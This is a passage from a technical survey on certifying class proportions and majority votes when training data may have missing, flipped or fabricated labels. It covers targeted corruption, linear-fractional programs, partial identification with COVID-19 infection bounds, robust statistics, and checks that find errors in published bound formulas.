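Faliszewski and colleagues call this the shared-resource model and show that any efficient method for separate budgets also yields one for a shared budget. The idea is to try the ways of dividing the total among the kinds. (Their printed proof, for two kinds, gives both the same limit. If the first limit is ℓ, the second should be the total minus ℓ.)

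A class proportion doesn't require this search, because flips always do the most. Suppose a file has s spam messages and o legitimate ones, with s at least 1. Each kind of change can lower the spam share in one way:

- Deleting a spam message leaves s − 1 spam and o legitimate.
- Adding a legitimate message leaves s spam and o + 1 legitimate.
- Flipping a spam message leaves s − 1 spam and o + 1 legitimate.

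The flip leaves no more spam and no fewer legitimate messages than either of the other changes, so its spam share is at least as low. The same argument with the labels exchanged shows that a flip can raise the share at least as much as either of the others. A deletion has the same effect on the share as a flip only in extreme cases, such as when there is only one spam message and deleting or flipping it lowers the share to 0.

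This comparison also works inside a mixture of changes. In any possible dataset, the analyst can replace a deletion of spam with a flip of the same row, or replace an added legitimate message with a flip of a remaining spam message. Neither replacement raises the spam share or uses more of the budget. If no spam remains to flip, the share is already 0. The interval for a shared budget is therefore

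[(c − B)/N, (c + B)/N],

again cut off at 0 and 1, and the most frequent label is certain to stay ahead exactly when its margin exceeds 2B.

| Five changes that lower the spam share | Spam | Legitimate | Spam share | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip five spam messages | 55 | 45 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Delete five spam messages | 55 | 40 | 0.579 | 15 |
| Add five legitimate messages | 60 | 45 | 0.571 | 15 |

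The last two rows of the table also show that missing messages are no more of a threat to the spam majority than fabricated ones, though the separate intervals may give the opposite impression. Five missing messages can lower the spam share further than five fabricated ones, but both leave a margin of 15 messages. A tie would take 20 missing messages (60/120) or 20 fabricated ones (40/80).

Replacing separate budgets with their total can widen the interval, because it removes the limit on each kind of change. The three budgets of 5 allow 15 changes altogether, but at most 5 can be flips. A shared budget of 15 would allow 15 flips, and the interval would widen from [0.50, 0.70] to [0.45, 0.75].

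The result also depends on counting every change equally. Levine and Feizi count a flip as one deletion and one insertion, so a total of 10 allows five flips, ten deletions or ten additions. These lower the spam share to 0.55, 0.556 and 0.545 respectively, so additions now lower it the most. But each unit of the total can reduce the margin by at most one, whichever kind of change it is used for, so the leading label is certain to stay ahead exactly when its margin exceeds the total.

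## Proofs when only some examples can be corrupted

So far any row could have any fault, but people often suspect a narrower problem. An employer may have lost some women's records but none of the men's, or a bank may have wrongly refused some loans without wrongly granting any. Such targeted corruption can affect only examples that meet a stated condition on their features, their label or both. Meyer and colleagues let the user attach a condition to each budget, so that only rows that meet it can be added, flipped or removed.

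A condition on which examples can be corrupted can only reduce the number of possible datasets, so the earlier intervals remain sound. How much narrower the intervals become depends mainly on whether the condition involves the label. In the experiments with decision trees, adding a condition also lets the tool certify more predictions.

### Conditions on the features

A condition on the features alone does not narrow the missing-data interval. Suppose only French messages can be missing from the 100. Five missing messages could still all be legitimate or all be spam, so the spam share again lies between 60/105 and 65/105.

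The exception is a leaf of a decision tree that no eligible row can reach. If only women's records are missing, a leaf that holds only men has no missing rows. The formula of Meyer and colleagues still allows for m missing rows in that leaf, so an analyst who wants a tight interval has to set m to zero there.

Flips and deletions are different because they apply to rows already in the file, and there may be few eligible ones. Let e be the number of eligible rows with the label in question and f the number of eligible rows without it. The bounds for flips are

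[(c − min(l, e))/N, (c + min(l, f))/N],

and the bounds for fabricated examples are

[(c − min(k, e))/(N − min(k, e)), c/(N − min(k, f))].

These are the formulas for small classes with e in place of c and f in place of N − c. The same proofs apply because they depend only on how many rows of each kind the analyst can change.

Suppose that only messages from the firm's own staff can have wrong labels, and that the file records 3 of these as spam and 12 as legitimate. With a budget of five flips, the spam share lies between 0.57 and 0.65. If staff messages might instead be fabricated, the share lies between 57/97 and 60/95, or about 0.588 and 0.632.

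### Conditions that name a label

When only examples with one particular label can be corrupted, the interval extends in only one direction from the recorded proportion. Suppose only spam can be missing, perhaps because a filter deleted some before anyone saved the file. Restoring spam never lowers the spam share, so the lower end is the recorded share of 60/100, and the upper end is still 65/105.

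| Fault | Only rows with the label | Spam share, budget of 5 | Only rows with other labels | Spam share, budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | c/N to (c + m)/(N + m) | 0.600 to 0.619 | c/(N + m) to c/N | 0.571 to 0.600 |
| Flipped | (c − l)/N to c/N | 0.550 to 0.600 | c/N to (c + l)/N | 0.600 to 0.650 |
| Fabricated | (c − k)/(N − k) to c/N | 0.579 to 0.600 | c/N to c/(N − k) | 0.600 to 0.632 |

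For flips and fabrications, the condition refers to the recorded label, and e and f limit the budgets as before. (The soundness checks show that one of the printed formulas for targeted deletions is wrong.) All these intervals are tight, because the recorded file gives one end and the dataset that uses the whole budget gives the other.

In the hiring example, the accepted share could not fall below 0.8 because the condition covered only rejections of Black applicants. If any one label could be wrong, it might be one of the four acceptances, and the share could fall to 0.6.

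Knowing exactly how many rows are missing also helps, but only under a label condition. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applications on file, 300 of them refusals, is missing up to 100 refusals and no approvals. The true refusal rate is then between 30% and about 36%. If the lender confirms that exactly 100 refusals are missing, the rate is 400/1,100, or about 36%.

Under these conditions, comparing two labels' intervals can be misleading when there are three or more labels. Suppose a file has 40 spam messages, 36 legitimate ones and 24 newsletters, and that up to 12 newsletters are missing. The spam share lies between 40/112 and 40/100 (about 0.357 to 0.400), and the legitimate share between 36/112 and 36/100 (about 0.321 to 0.360). The intervals overlap because spam has its lowest share when all 12 newsletters are missing, while legitimate mail has its highest when none are. Comparing the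 intervals therefore does not certify that spam is more common than legitimate mail, even though every possible dataset has 40 spam messages and 36 legitimate ones.

Statisticians meet the same difficulty when they bound a treatment's effect by subtracting one range from another. *The Missing Corner* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which the average outcome lies between 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and between 0.5 and 0.7 with it. The two averages always differ by exactly 0.2, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from 0 to 0.4. Bounding the difference directly avoids this problem. For the messages, that is the difference between the two counts, which is always 4.

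### When two budgets cover the same example

Combining targeted budgets can loosen the formula, because it may count the same example twice. Suppose a file has N = 10 rows, of which c = 5 carry the label, and the budgets allow one flip and one deletion. Only one row is eligible for a flip, and the same row is the only one eligible for deletion. It carries the label. The combined formula subtracts one row for the flip and another for the deletion, giving

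(5 − 1 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 3/9.

No possible dataset has this proportion. Flipping the row gives 4/10, and deleting it gives 4/9 whether or not it was flipped first. The true minimum is therefore 4/10.

If no rows are missing and the conditions concern only features, counting the eligible rows once corrects the lower end. Let A be the largest number of rows that can lose the label through flips, which is the smaller of l and the number of such rows eligible for a flip. Let D be the corresponding number for deletions, and u the number of rows with the label that are eligible for at least one of the two. At most T = min(u, A + D) rows can lose the label or leave the file. A flip lowers the share at least as much as a deletion, so the worst case uses A flips and then T − A deletions:

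lower end = (c − T)/(N − T + A).

In the example, A, D, u and T are all 1, which gives 4/10.

Meyer and colleagues describe another way the bound can fail to be tight. In their example, two of seven rows have the label, and only one of those two is eligible for a flip. The calculation allows two missing rows and two flips. The formula in their appendix treats added rows as eligible too, so it removes the label from both original rows that have it and gives a minimum of 0. But flipping an added row doesn't remove the label from the ineligible original row. The true minimum is 1/9, reached by adding two rows with the other label and flipping the one eligible row.

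### Separate budgets for groups

An analyst may have a different budget for each group of rows. Suppose the 100 messages come from two offices. Up to five spam labels may be wrong in the first office and up to two in the second, but the first office recorded only three spam messages. At most 3 + 2 = 5 spam labels can then be wrong, so the spam share is at least 0.55. In general, one applies the limit within each group before adding:

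lower end = (c − Σ min(l, e))/N,

where the sum runs over the groups, each with its own l and e. To combine several budgets of the same kind, Meyer and colleagues add them together and allow the total to fall on any row that meets at least one of the conditions. Here that would allow seven flips among all 60 spam messages, giving a lower end of 0.53, which is sound but loose.

Groups can also overlap, as when one budget covers women and another covers part-time staff. Liang and colleagues handle overlapping conditions on missing rows by dividing the possible rows into cells, so that all rows in a cell meet the same conditions. A set of n conditions can produce up to 2ⁿ cells, but many are impossible, and a logic solver removes those. An integer program then determines how many missing rows to put in each remaining cell.

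The worst case isn't always obvious. In one of their examples, between 50 and 100 sales are missing from the first of two days, each worth at most 129.99. Between 75 and 125 are missing from the two days together, each worth at most 149.99. The missing sales have the largest possible total value when only 50, the minimum allowed, are from the first day and 75 are from the second, where each can be worth more.

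Liang and colleagues prove that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Their program can save time by ending its search for impossible cells early. Any impossible cells it misses may widen the range but can't make it unsound.

### Faults with different costs

Some faults may be harder to believe than others. For example, if two annotators checked every label, wrong labels should be rare, and an analyst might charge 3 for a flip and 1 for a deletion, with a total budget of 10. For the 100 messages, the main ways to lower the spam share are:

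| Spam labels flipped | Spam messages deleted | Spam share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50/90 ≈ 0.556 |
| 1 | 7 | 52/93 ≈ 0.559 |
| 2 | 4 | 54/96 ≈ 0.563 |
| 3 | 1 | 56/99 ≈ 0.566 |

When every fault used the same amount of the corruption budget, flips lowered the share most, but here deletions do. With fractional flips allowed, the two would be equally effective if each flip used 2.25 units of the budget.

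To find the minimum without listing every combination, let x be the number of spam labels flipped and y the number of spam messages deleted. We want the smallest value of

(60 − x − y)/(100 − y), where 3x + y ≤ 10 and neither x nor y is negative.

This is a linear-fractional program, which optimizes a ratio of two linear functions under linear constraints. The constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10/3, 0) and (0, 10).

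The minimum is always at a corner. Along any straight line through the triangle, the share has the form (a + bt)/(d + et), where t is the position on the line. Its derivative is (bd − ae)/(d + et)², whose sign doesn't depend on t, so the share only rises, only falls or stays constant along the line. From any point in the triangle, one can therefore move in a straight line to an edge, and then along the edge to a corner, without raising the share. The shares at the three corners are 0.6, about 0.567 and about 0.556.

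With many groups and kinds of fault, there are too many corners to list. Charnes and Cooper (1962), in *Programming with linear fractional functionals*, showed how to turn such a problem into an ordinary linear program, which standard software can solve. The method rescales the variables so that the denominator becomes 1. With t = 1/(100 − y), u = xt and v = yt, the problem is to minimize

60t − u − v, where 100t − v = 1, 3u + v ≤ 10t, and none of the variables is negative.

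The solution is t = 1/90, u = 0 and v = 10/90, which corresponds to ten deletions and a share of 50/90.

According to *Identifying the Effects of a Program Offer* (2017), this conversion requires that the constraints allow at least one solution and keep the variables within finite limits, and that the denominator always be positive. For a class proportion, the denominator can be zero only if the whole file could be fabricated.

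The same method can handle the overlap example if we require x + y ≤ 1, where x and y are the numbers of flips and deletions of the one eligible row. The minimum of (5 − x − y)/(10 − y) is then 4/10. The combined formula is loose because it limits x and y separately.

A linear program can return fractions of rows, which no dataset contains. Its interval is sound because it considers every whole-number solution, but it may be too wide because it also considers fractional ones. If flips were the only possible fault in the example, the program would flip 3⅓ labels and return a minimum of 0.567, while the true minimum is 0.57. The extra width is usually small in a large file. Banks, Glinnan and Komarova (2025), in *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data*, use a similar relaxation to bound income inequality when only income brackets are known, and show that the error shrinks at least as fast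 as 1/n for n incomes. For an exact answer, Anzai (1974), in *On Integer Fractional Programming*, gives an algorithm that solves a series of integer linear programs and always finishes.

When each variable has only its own upper and lower limits, the problem can be solved without a solver, using a one-pass rule that Charnes and Cooper (1971) derive in *An Explicit General Solution in Linear Fractional Programming*. Suppose three batches of messages may be missing: up to 20 messages that are 90% spam, up to 30 that are 70% spam, and up to 10 that are 40% spam, where any part of a batch has the same mix as the whole. To find the highest possible spam share, the analyst adds batches in descending order of spam content, as long as the next batch has a higher share than the file with the earlier batches included. The first batch raises the share from 60/100 to 78/120, or 0.65, and the second raises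 it to 99/150, or 0.66. The third would lower it, so the maximum is 0.66. Starting instead with the batch lowest in spam, and adding batches only while they lower the share, gives a minimum of 64/110, or about 0.58.

### Bounds on averages in databases

A class proportion is a simple kind of average, and database researchers have studied how to bound averages in general. Liang and colleagues find the largest average by repeated guessing. For each guess r, they allow missing rows only if their values are at least r, compute the largest sum and its row count, and check whether the resulting average exceeds r. If it does, they try a higher guess.

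Banks and colleagues also search by guessing a value r for the ratio. A class proportion is at least r exactly when the count minus r times the size is at least zero. This expression is linear, so testing each guess requires solving only a linear problem.

Another approach considers every way of repairing a database that contradicts itself. *Computing Range Consistent Answers to Aggregation Queries via Rewriting* (2024) defines a range from the smallest to the largest value of a total or other summary across all repairs. If some repair leaves no rows to summarize, the result is a special symbol. For a class proportion, that symbol would replace the [0, 1] used by convention when the clean file might be empty.

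Averages are often the hardest summaries to handle. *Analyzing Deviations from Monotonic Trends through Database Repair* (2025) studies which rows to remove so that a summary consistently rises or falls. Its exact algorithm is fast for counts but scales poorly for averages, so a comparison on large tables used only a heuristic for averages. A class proportion avoids much of this difficulty because it averages only zeros and ones, so all eligible rows with the same value have the same effect.

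*Efficient Uncertainty Tracking for Complex Queries with Attribute-level Bounds* (Feng, Glavic and colleagues, 2021) allows both the values and the presence of rows to be uncertain. It stores a lower limit, a best guess and an upper limit for each value and for the number of times each row occurs. This can represent a wrong label, a fabricated row or a missing one, and the limits remain sound through long chains of calculations. But the limits apply to individual rows, so they don't directly express a cap on total errors, such as "at most five of these 60 spam labels are wrong". Marking all 60 labels as uncertain would lower the minimum spam share from 0.55 under that cap to 0.

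## Theory for populations: partial identification and robust statistics

The intervals so far apply to one file, but people often want to know about the population it came from, such as all the mail a firm receives. Econometricians have derived intervals for populations, and these closely match the intervals for a file. In robust statistics, the assumptions about errors are the same, but the goal is to find estimates that errors cannot change much.

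### Errors in unknown places

Partial identification is the study of what data and stated assumptions imply about a quantity when they don't determine it exactly. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) applies it to a population in which some recorded values are wrong. The analyst can't tell which ones, but knows that their share is at most λ, where λ < 1. *Econometrica* published a later version in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*.

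Let Q be the probability that a recorded label is spam, and suppose for now that errors make up exactly λ of the records. Let G be the spam share among the error-free records and B the recorded spam share among the errors. Then

Q = (1 − λ)G + λB, so G = (Q − λB)/(1 − λ).

The data determine Q but not B, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The spam share of the error-free part therefore lies between

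(Q − λ)/(1 − λ) and Q/(1 − λ).

The true share in the whole population also depends on the correct labels of the errors. If T is the spam share among the errors once somebody has corrected them, the true share is (1 − λ)G + λT, which equals Q − λB + λT. Since B and T can each be anything from 0 to 1, it lies between

Q − λ and Q + λ.

Both intervals are cut off at 0 and 1. A smaller share of errors gives narrower intervals inside these, so an upper limit on the share is enough to give valid bounds.

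With Q = c/N and λ = k/N, the first interval becomes (c − k)/(N − k) to c/(N − k), the bounds for fabricated examples. With λ = l/N, the second becomes (c − l)/N to (c + l)/N, the bounds for flipped labels. The first interval bounds the class proportion after the erroneous examples are removed, as fabricated rows would be, and the second bounds it after their labels are corrected.

Horowitz and Manski prove that both intervals are tight. In a population, every value between the two ends is possible, whereas with five flips among 100 messages only eleven values were possible. But the proportions of several labels can't all reach their upper ends at once. If 45% of the mail is spam, 30% is legitimate and 25% is newsletters, and λ is 0.03, the upper ends are 48%, 33% and 28%, which add up to 109%.

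The recorded share Q is always inside both intervals, so the data alone can never rule out that there are no errors.

Horowitz and Manski give the example of US household incomes in 1989. The Census Bureau did not interview 4.5% of the households in its survey, and about 8% of the people in the other households gave incomplete answers about income. The Bureau filled the gaps with estimates and published the reported and estimated incomes together. At most 12.1% of the households therefore had an estimated income. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. The share among households that answered in full therefore lies between 44.8% and 58.6%, and the share that all households would have reported lies between 39.4% and 63.6%.

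The second interval is so wide partly because the published figures don't show which incomes were estimated. If they did, an analyst could treat those incomes as missing, and the interval would be at most 12.1 percentage points wide instead of 24.2.

### When errors are unrelated to the truth

Horowitz and Manski call it "corrupted sampling" when errors may depend on the true values in any way, as when annotators mislabel only spam, and "contaminated sampling" when errors occur independently of the true values. Under contaminated sampling, erroneous records have the same mix of true labels as the rest, so T = G and the narrower interval for G also holds for the whole population. For mislabeled messages with λ = 0.05, assuming independence reduces the width of the interval for T from 0.10 to 0.053.

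This still allows the errors to have any recorded labels. If there are only two labels and every error reverses the true one, then B = 1 − G, and solving for G gives

G = (Q − λ)/(1 − 2λ).

For the messages this is 0.55/0.90, or about 0.611. If the share of wrong labels is between 0 and 0.05, the true spam share lies between 0.6 and 0.611. This interval is about a ninth as wide as the original, but it is valid only if annotators mislabel spam and legitimate mail at the same rate. If they mostly mistake newsletters for spam, the interval is wrong.

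Independence is often implausible for surveys too. Wüthrich (2013) notes in *Set Identification of Generalized Linear Predictors* that misreporting of income, drug use or health often depends on the true answer, and he suggests assuming only the direction of the error. Suppose 10% of respondents say they use a drug and up to 5% of answers are wrong. If at least as many respondents conceal drug use as falsely claim it, the true share lies between 10% and 15%. Adding independence narrows the range to between 10% and about 10.5%.

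### Missing outcomes and hidden observations

In Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, the missing values are known to be missing, and the problem is that they could be anything. Suppose we observe a share v of the population, and that a share Q of the observed part has the label. The true share then lies between

vQ and vQ + (1 − v).

If we observe N rows, c of them in the class, and another m rows are missing, then v = N/(N + m) and Q = c/N. The bounds become c/(N + m) and (c + m)/(N + m), which form the missing-data interval for a file.

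Researchers often assume instead that outcomes are missing at random, which in the simplest case means that the missing rows have the same mix of labels as the observed ones. The true share is then Q. Manski points out that the data can't refute this assumption, because it concerns only unobserved outcomes. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He therefore recommends starting with the interval that needs no such assumptions and then showing how much each added assumption narrows it.

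The imprecise Dirichlet model, which has the same formula with s in place of m, comes from a different problem. Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), wanted predictions that don't depend on how one divides the outcomes into categories. His example is a bag of colored marbles with unknown contents. In the version in Bernard's lecture notes, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006), six draws give three blue marbles, two green and one red, and the question is how likely the next marble is to be red. One standard Bayesian rule adds one imaginary marble to each category. The probability of red is then 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "other", but 2/9 if they are red, blue and green.

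With s = 2, Walley's model gives the interval from 1/8 to 3/8 under either set of categories. The missing-data interval is the same for six visible marbles and two hidden ones, which might both be red or both be another color. Bernard also describes s as the number of observations needed to halve the interval's initial width of 1.

But the model can't handle wrong labels. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) prove in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* that if any category has some chance of being mistaken for any other, the interval is [0, 1], however small that chance is and however many observations there are. This happens because the model includes starting guesses arbitrarily close to certainty that all marbles are red. Someone that certain will always find it more likely that a blue marble was misread than that it was really blue. Budgets avoid this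 problem because, if at most five labels can be flipped, nobody can dismiss all 40 legitimate messages as errors.

### An application to COVID-19

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses both missing outcomes and wrong labels. Early in the pandemic, most people had not been tested, so their infection status was missing. Some infected people had also tested negative. Manski and Molinari assume that positive results were always right, so the only errors were false negatives.

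By 6 April 2020, 1.7% of people in New York State had been tested, and 40.8% of those had tested positive. Without assumptions about the untested 98.3%, an interval for the infection rate would be at least 0.983 wide. Manski and Molinari assume that between 10% and 40% of people with negative results were infected. They also assume that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people, which is plausible because most tests required symptoms or close contact with a known case.

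For the upper end, the infected share of tested people is at most

0.408 + 0.4 × 0.592 = 0.645.

The rate among untested people is at most the same, so 0.645 is also the upper end for the whole population. The lower end assumes that no untested person was infected:

0.017 × (0.408 + 0.1 × 0.592) ≈ 0.008.

| Place, 6 April 2020 | Share tested | Positive share of tests | Bounds on the share infected |
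|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.005 | 0.195 | 0.001 to 0.517 |
| New York | 0.017 | 0.408 | 0.008 to 0.645 |
| Italy | 0.012 | 0.184 | 0.003 to 0.510 |

Even these wide intervals lead to a useful conclusion. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died by that date. Taking the official death count as accurate, Manski and Molinari find that deaths were at most 8.6% of all infections, because there were more infections than confirmed cases. (Some infected people would still have died later, so this is not a limit on the eventual death rate.)

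More testing helped only a little. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, gives bounds of 0.017 to 0.618 for New York on 24 April. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* obtains much narrower intervals by modeling how people were selected for testing, but notes that allowing for doubt about the model would widen them.

### The worst case before seeing the data

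In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), Peter Huber studied contaminated sampling, in which a share 1 − λ of the data comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can come from any distribution. He looked for an estimate of the center of the distribution of interest that performs best in the worst case.

In robust statistics, one holds the clean distribution fixed and asks, before seeing the data, how far errors could push an estimate. Much research on poisoning does the same. Horowitz and Manski instead hold the recorded distribution fixed and ask which clean distributions are consistent with it. They argue that the robust view is more cautious than necessary, since the data can rule out some outcomes that seemed possible beforehand.

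Suppose a file lists ten incomes, at most one of which is fabricated. Before we see the file, one fabricated income could have moved the average by any amount. Suppose we then find nine incomes of $30,000 and one of $1 million. By deleting each in turn, we can calculate that the average of the genuine incomes is $30,000 if the $1 million is fabricated, about $138,000 if one of the others is, and $127,000 if none is. But if one person's income was instead recorded wrongly, its true value could be anything, so even after seeing the file we can't put an upper limit on the true average.

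Statisticians measure how well an estimate resists errors by its breakdown point, the largest share of the data that can be wrong before the errors can push the estimate to the limit of its range. The median has a breakdown point of one half, while the average has a breakdown point of zero if values are unlimited, because one sufficiently large error can move it any distance.

Horowitz and Manski define a corresponding breakdown point for the interval, calculated from the recorded data. For a probability, it is the smaller of Q and 1 − Q, which is 0.4 for the 100 messages. If 40 labels could be wrong, all the messages might be spam. Chavez-Martin del Campo (2006), in *Partial Identification of Poverty Measures with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, applies the same idea to poverty and finds that the share of people below the poverty line breaks down at least as easily as common measures that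 also reflect how poor those people are.

For a majority vote, however, the breakdown point of the proportion is misleading. It measures the distance to a share of 0 or 1, so it suggests that the file can tolerate nearly 40 wrong labels, although ten wrong spam labels are enough to produce a tie. The margin is the better guide because it measures the distance to a changed vote.

### Should one report a single number?

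Horowitz and Manski object that robust statisticians report point estimates of quantities that their own assumptions don't determine. Even unlimited data would reveal only the recorded distribution, which many clean distributions could have produced.

Poverty figures for Mexico show how much uncertainty a point estimate can leave out. Chavez-Martin del Campo cites research that put the share of the population in poverty at either 14% or 76.6%, a difference of 57 million people, depending on how the researchers corrected for misreported incomes.

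One argument for robust point estimates is that they don't require a precise value of λ. Horowitz and Manski reply that without an upper limit on the share of errors, nobody can say how far the estimate might be from the truth. They also argue that robust statisticians implicitly rely on such a limit, since a breakdown point is useful only if you know whether the share of errors is below it. Hampel and colleagues, in their 1986 textbook *Robust Statistics*, suggest that routine data commonly contain 1% to 10% gross errors.

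A better argument is that some decisions need a single number, such as how many people a firm should hire to review spam. If the firm wants to minimize the largest possible error in its estimate of the spam share, it should use the midpoint of the interval. With up to five fabricated messages, the midpoint is 57.5/95, or about 0.605, which is off by at most about 0.026, while the recorded share of 0.6 could be off by about 0.032. With up to five flips, the midpoint is the recorded share.

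The disagreement matters little in practice for a class proportion, because the interval takes two divisions to compute and any sensible point estimate is close to its middle. Robust estimates are more valuable for averages of quantities with no fixed limit, such as income, where a single gross error can make the ordinary average useless and the interval may have no upper end.

### Sampling error

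Even a file without faults would rarely have exactly the same spam share as the population it came from. If the clean file is a random sample of N independent messages, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its share differs from the population's by t or more:

chance ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of

t = √(ln 40/(2N)),

which is 0.136 for N = 100 and 0.014 for N = 10,000. If at most a share λ of the labels is wrong, the recorded share is within λ of the clean file's share. The population's share is therefore within λ + t of the recorded one, with at least 95% confidence. This holds even if somebody chose which labels to change after seeing the whole file.

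| Messages in the file | Sampling margin | Corruption margin, λ = 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.050 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

From 738 messages on, corruption contributes more than sampling. Collecting more mail of the same quality cannot reduce the total below 0.05, so beyond that size it may be more useful to check labels. But if the budget is a fixed number of errors, its effect shrinks as the data grow. Five wrong labels in 10,000 can move the share by at most 0.0005. The imprecise Dirichlet model behaves the same way because s stays fixed.

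A limit on the probability of an error is also weaker than a limit on the number of errors in the file. If each of 100 labels independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 38% chance that more than five are wrong. A limit of nine errors would hold about 97% of the time.

Sampling error doesn't arise when the question is about the file itself, such as whether a tree trained on the clean version would make the same prediction. Manski and Molinari leave sampling error out for a similar reason. Their data are complete counts of the tests in each place, and they know of no reasonable way to treat a whole state or country as a random sample of something larger.

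### When errors come in batches

The corruption margin is unavoidable if we know only the share of errors, but knowing where the data came from can reduce it. Suppose that many offices each supply a random sample of 100 messages, that the true spam share is 0.6 everywhere, and that 5% of the offices supply false data. The shares reported by honest offices will vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an office that reports no spam will be easy to spot.

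Dishonest offices can do little to change the median office's spam share. Even if they all report no spam, the median among all offices is at about the 47th percentile of the honest ones, which is about 0.003 below 0.6 by a normal approximation. The overall spam share would fall by 0.03, to 0.57.

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2018) study this problem with any number of labels. They show that if a small share λ of the batches is arbitrary and each batch has n examples, the error can be reduced to the order of λ/√n, given enough batches. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with unlimited batches. With one example per batch, the limit is again of order λ.

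Their general method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of labels. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method with nearly the same accuracy.

The improvement depends on honest batches having nearly the same distribution. If their distributions can differ from the target by up to η, Qiao and Valiant show that an error of order η remains, however large the batches are. The improvement also requires the faults to be concentrated in a few batches. If 5% of the labels are wrong in every office, no office stands out, and the median of the offices' shares moves as far as the overall share.

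## How the bounds are checked for soundness

Published formulas are sometimes wrong, and a wrong formula can produce a false certificate. For example, one formula in the appendix by Meyer and colleagues can give an interval that excludes the recorded class proportion, even though the recorded dataset is always one of the possible datasets. A short program quickly finds such an error, which readers can easily miss in a proof.

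### What each kind of check can show

One written proof can cover every file and every budget, but it relies on readers to notice mistakes, and authors tend to skip steps that look routine. For targeted corruption, Meyer and colleagues prove the formula for missing examples and say that the proofs for flipped and fabricated ones are similar, but their formula for fabricated examples is wrong. A proof of a formula also doesn't cover a program that computes something slightly different. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* that programmers often modify neural network certifiers to trade precision against speed, and that the original proofs don't cover the modified versions.

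Exhaustive enumeration tries every combination of changes to a small file and finds the exact lowest and highest proportions. This shows whether the bounds are unsound or loose in the cases enumerated, but not whether they hold for larger files.

Random search generates possible datasets at random and looks for one whose class proportion lies outside the interval. One such dataset disproves soundness, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of soundness, because the worst cases can be extremely rare. Suppose a file has 600 messages labeled spam and 400 labeled legitimate, and up to 50 labels are wrong. The true spam share is lowest if 50 of the messages labeled spam are actually legitimate. If a program picks 50 rows at random to relabel, the chance that all of them are labeled spam is about one in 290 billion. Random search is still useful where enumeration is too slow, as when every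 possible dataset requires training a new decision tree.

The fourth option is a proof that a computer finds or checks. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, or proves that there are none. To test the lower end of the missing-data interval, one asks it for a file and a set of restored rows whose share is below c/(N + m). After cross-multiplying, the condition is

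(c + a)(N + m) < c(N + a + b),

where a and b are the restored rows with and without the label. No such values exist, because

(c + a)(N + m) − c(N + a + b) = a(N − c) + am + c(m − b),

and no term on the right can be negative. A computer can confirm this identity by multiplying out both sides.

A proof is often easier if the variables can be any real numbers. Such a proof also covers whole numbers, but a counterexample with fractions of rows may not correspond to any dataset. The person using the solver also has to state the claim correctly, because a solver can prove a statement that differs from the formula in the paper or the program.

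### Counting changes instead of datasets

Because the class proportion depends only on counts, the program can loop over the number of rows of each kind that change. If any row can have any fault, no row needs more than one, so the following steps cover every possible proportion:

1. Choose how many rows to add with the label (a) and without it (b), where a + b ≤ m.
2. Choose how many recorded rows lose the label (u ≤ c) and how many gain it (v ≤ N − c), where u + v ≤ l.
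3. Choose how many of the other recorded rows to delete with the label (x ≤ c − u) and without it (y ≤ N − c − v), where x + y ≤ k.
4. Compute the new count, c + a − u + v − x, and the new size, N + a + b − x − y. If the size is zero, record that the clean file could be empty. Otherwise, compare the new proportion with the lowest and highest so far.

For the 100 messages with all three budgets at 5, each of the first three steps has 21 choices, which gives 21³ = 9,261 combinations. The spam share among them ranges from 50/100 to 70/100, which matches the combined formula.

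To test a formula, the program repeats this for many small files and compares the formula's interval with the exact range each time. The 11,250 cases with up to 12 rows and budgets from 0 to 4 require fewer than 38 million combinations in total.

The test files must vary everything that the formula uses. Testing only files with two labels can miss errors, because a formula that adds up separate terms for the other labels can be right with two labels and wrong with three. This can happen even though the true range for one label depends only on how many rows have that label and how many don't.

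For targeted corruption, the program groups the rows by label and by the faults they can have, then loops over the number of changes in each group. If flipping a label can make a row eligible for deletion, the program has to add, flip and delete in that order, updating the groups after each step.

### Errors in the printed formulas

This kind of check reveals five errors in the formulas and examples in the paper by Meyer and colleagues. The errors differ greatly in importance.

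| Where the error is | Printed result | Correct result | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted deletions, lower end (Equation 14) | 4/7 | 4/9 | can certify something false |
| Combined formula in the appendix's soundness proof, lower end | 8 | 0 | gives an impossible interval |
| Untargeted deletions, upper end (Equation 11) | 4/8 | 4/9 | can miss a valid certificate |
| Example of a loose combined bound, lower end | 0 | 1/9 | can miss a valid certificate |
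| Worked example for missing data, lower end | 4/10 | 5/10 | none, since the formula is right |

The first error concerns fabricated examples when rows with two or more labels are eligible. Take a file of ten rows, five of which have the label in question. Only one of those five can be fabricated. Three rows with a second label can also be fabricated, but two rows with a third label cannot. With a budget of k = 3, there are only seven combinations to check:

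| Deleted rows with the label | No others deleted | One other | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/10 | 5/9 | 5/8 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 4/8 | 4/7 | over budget |

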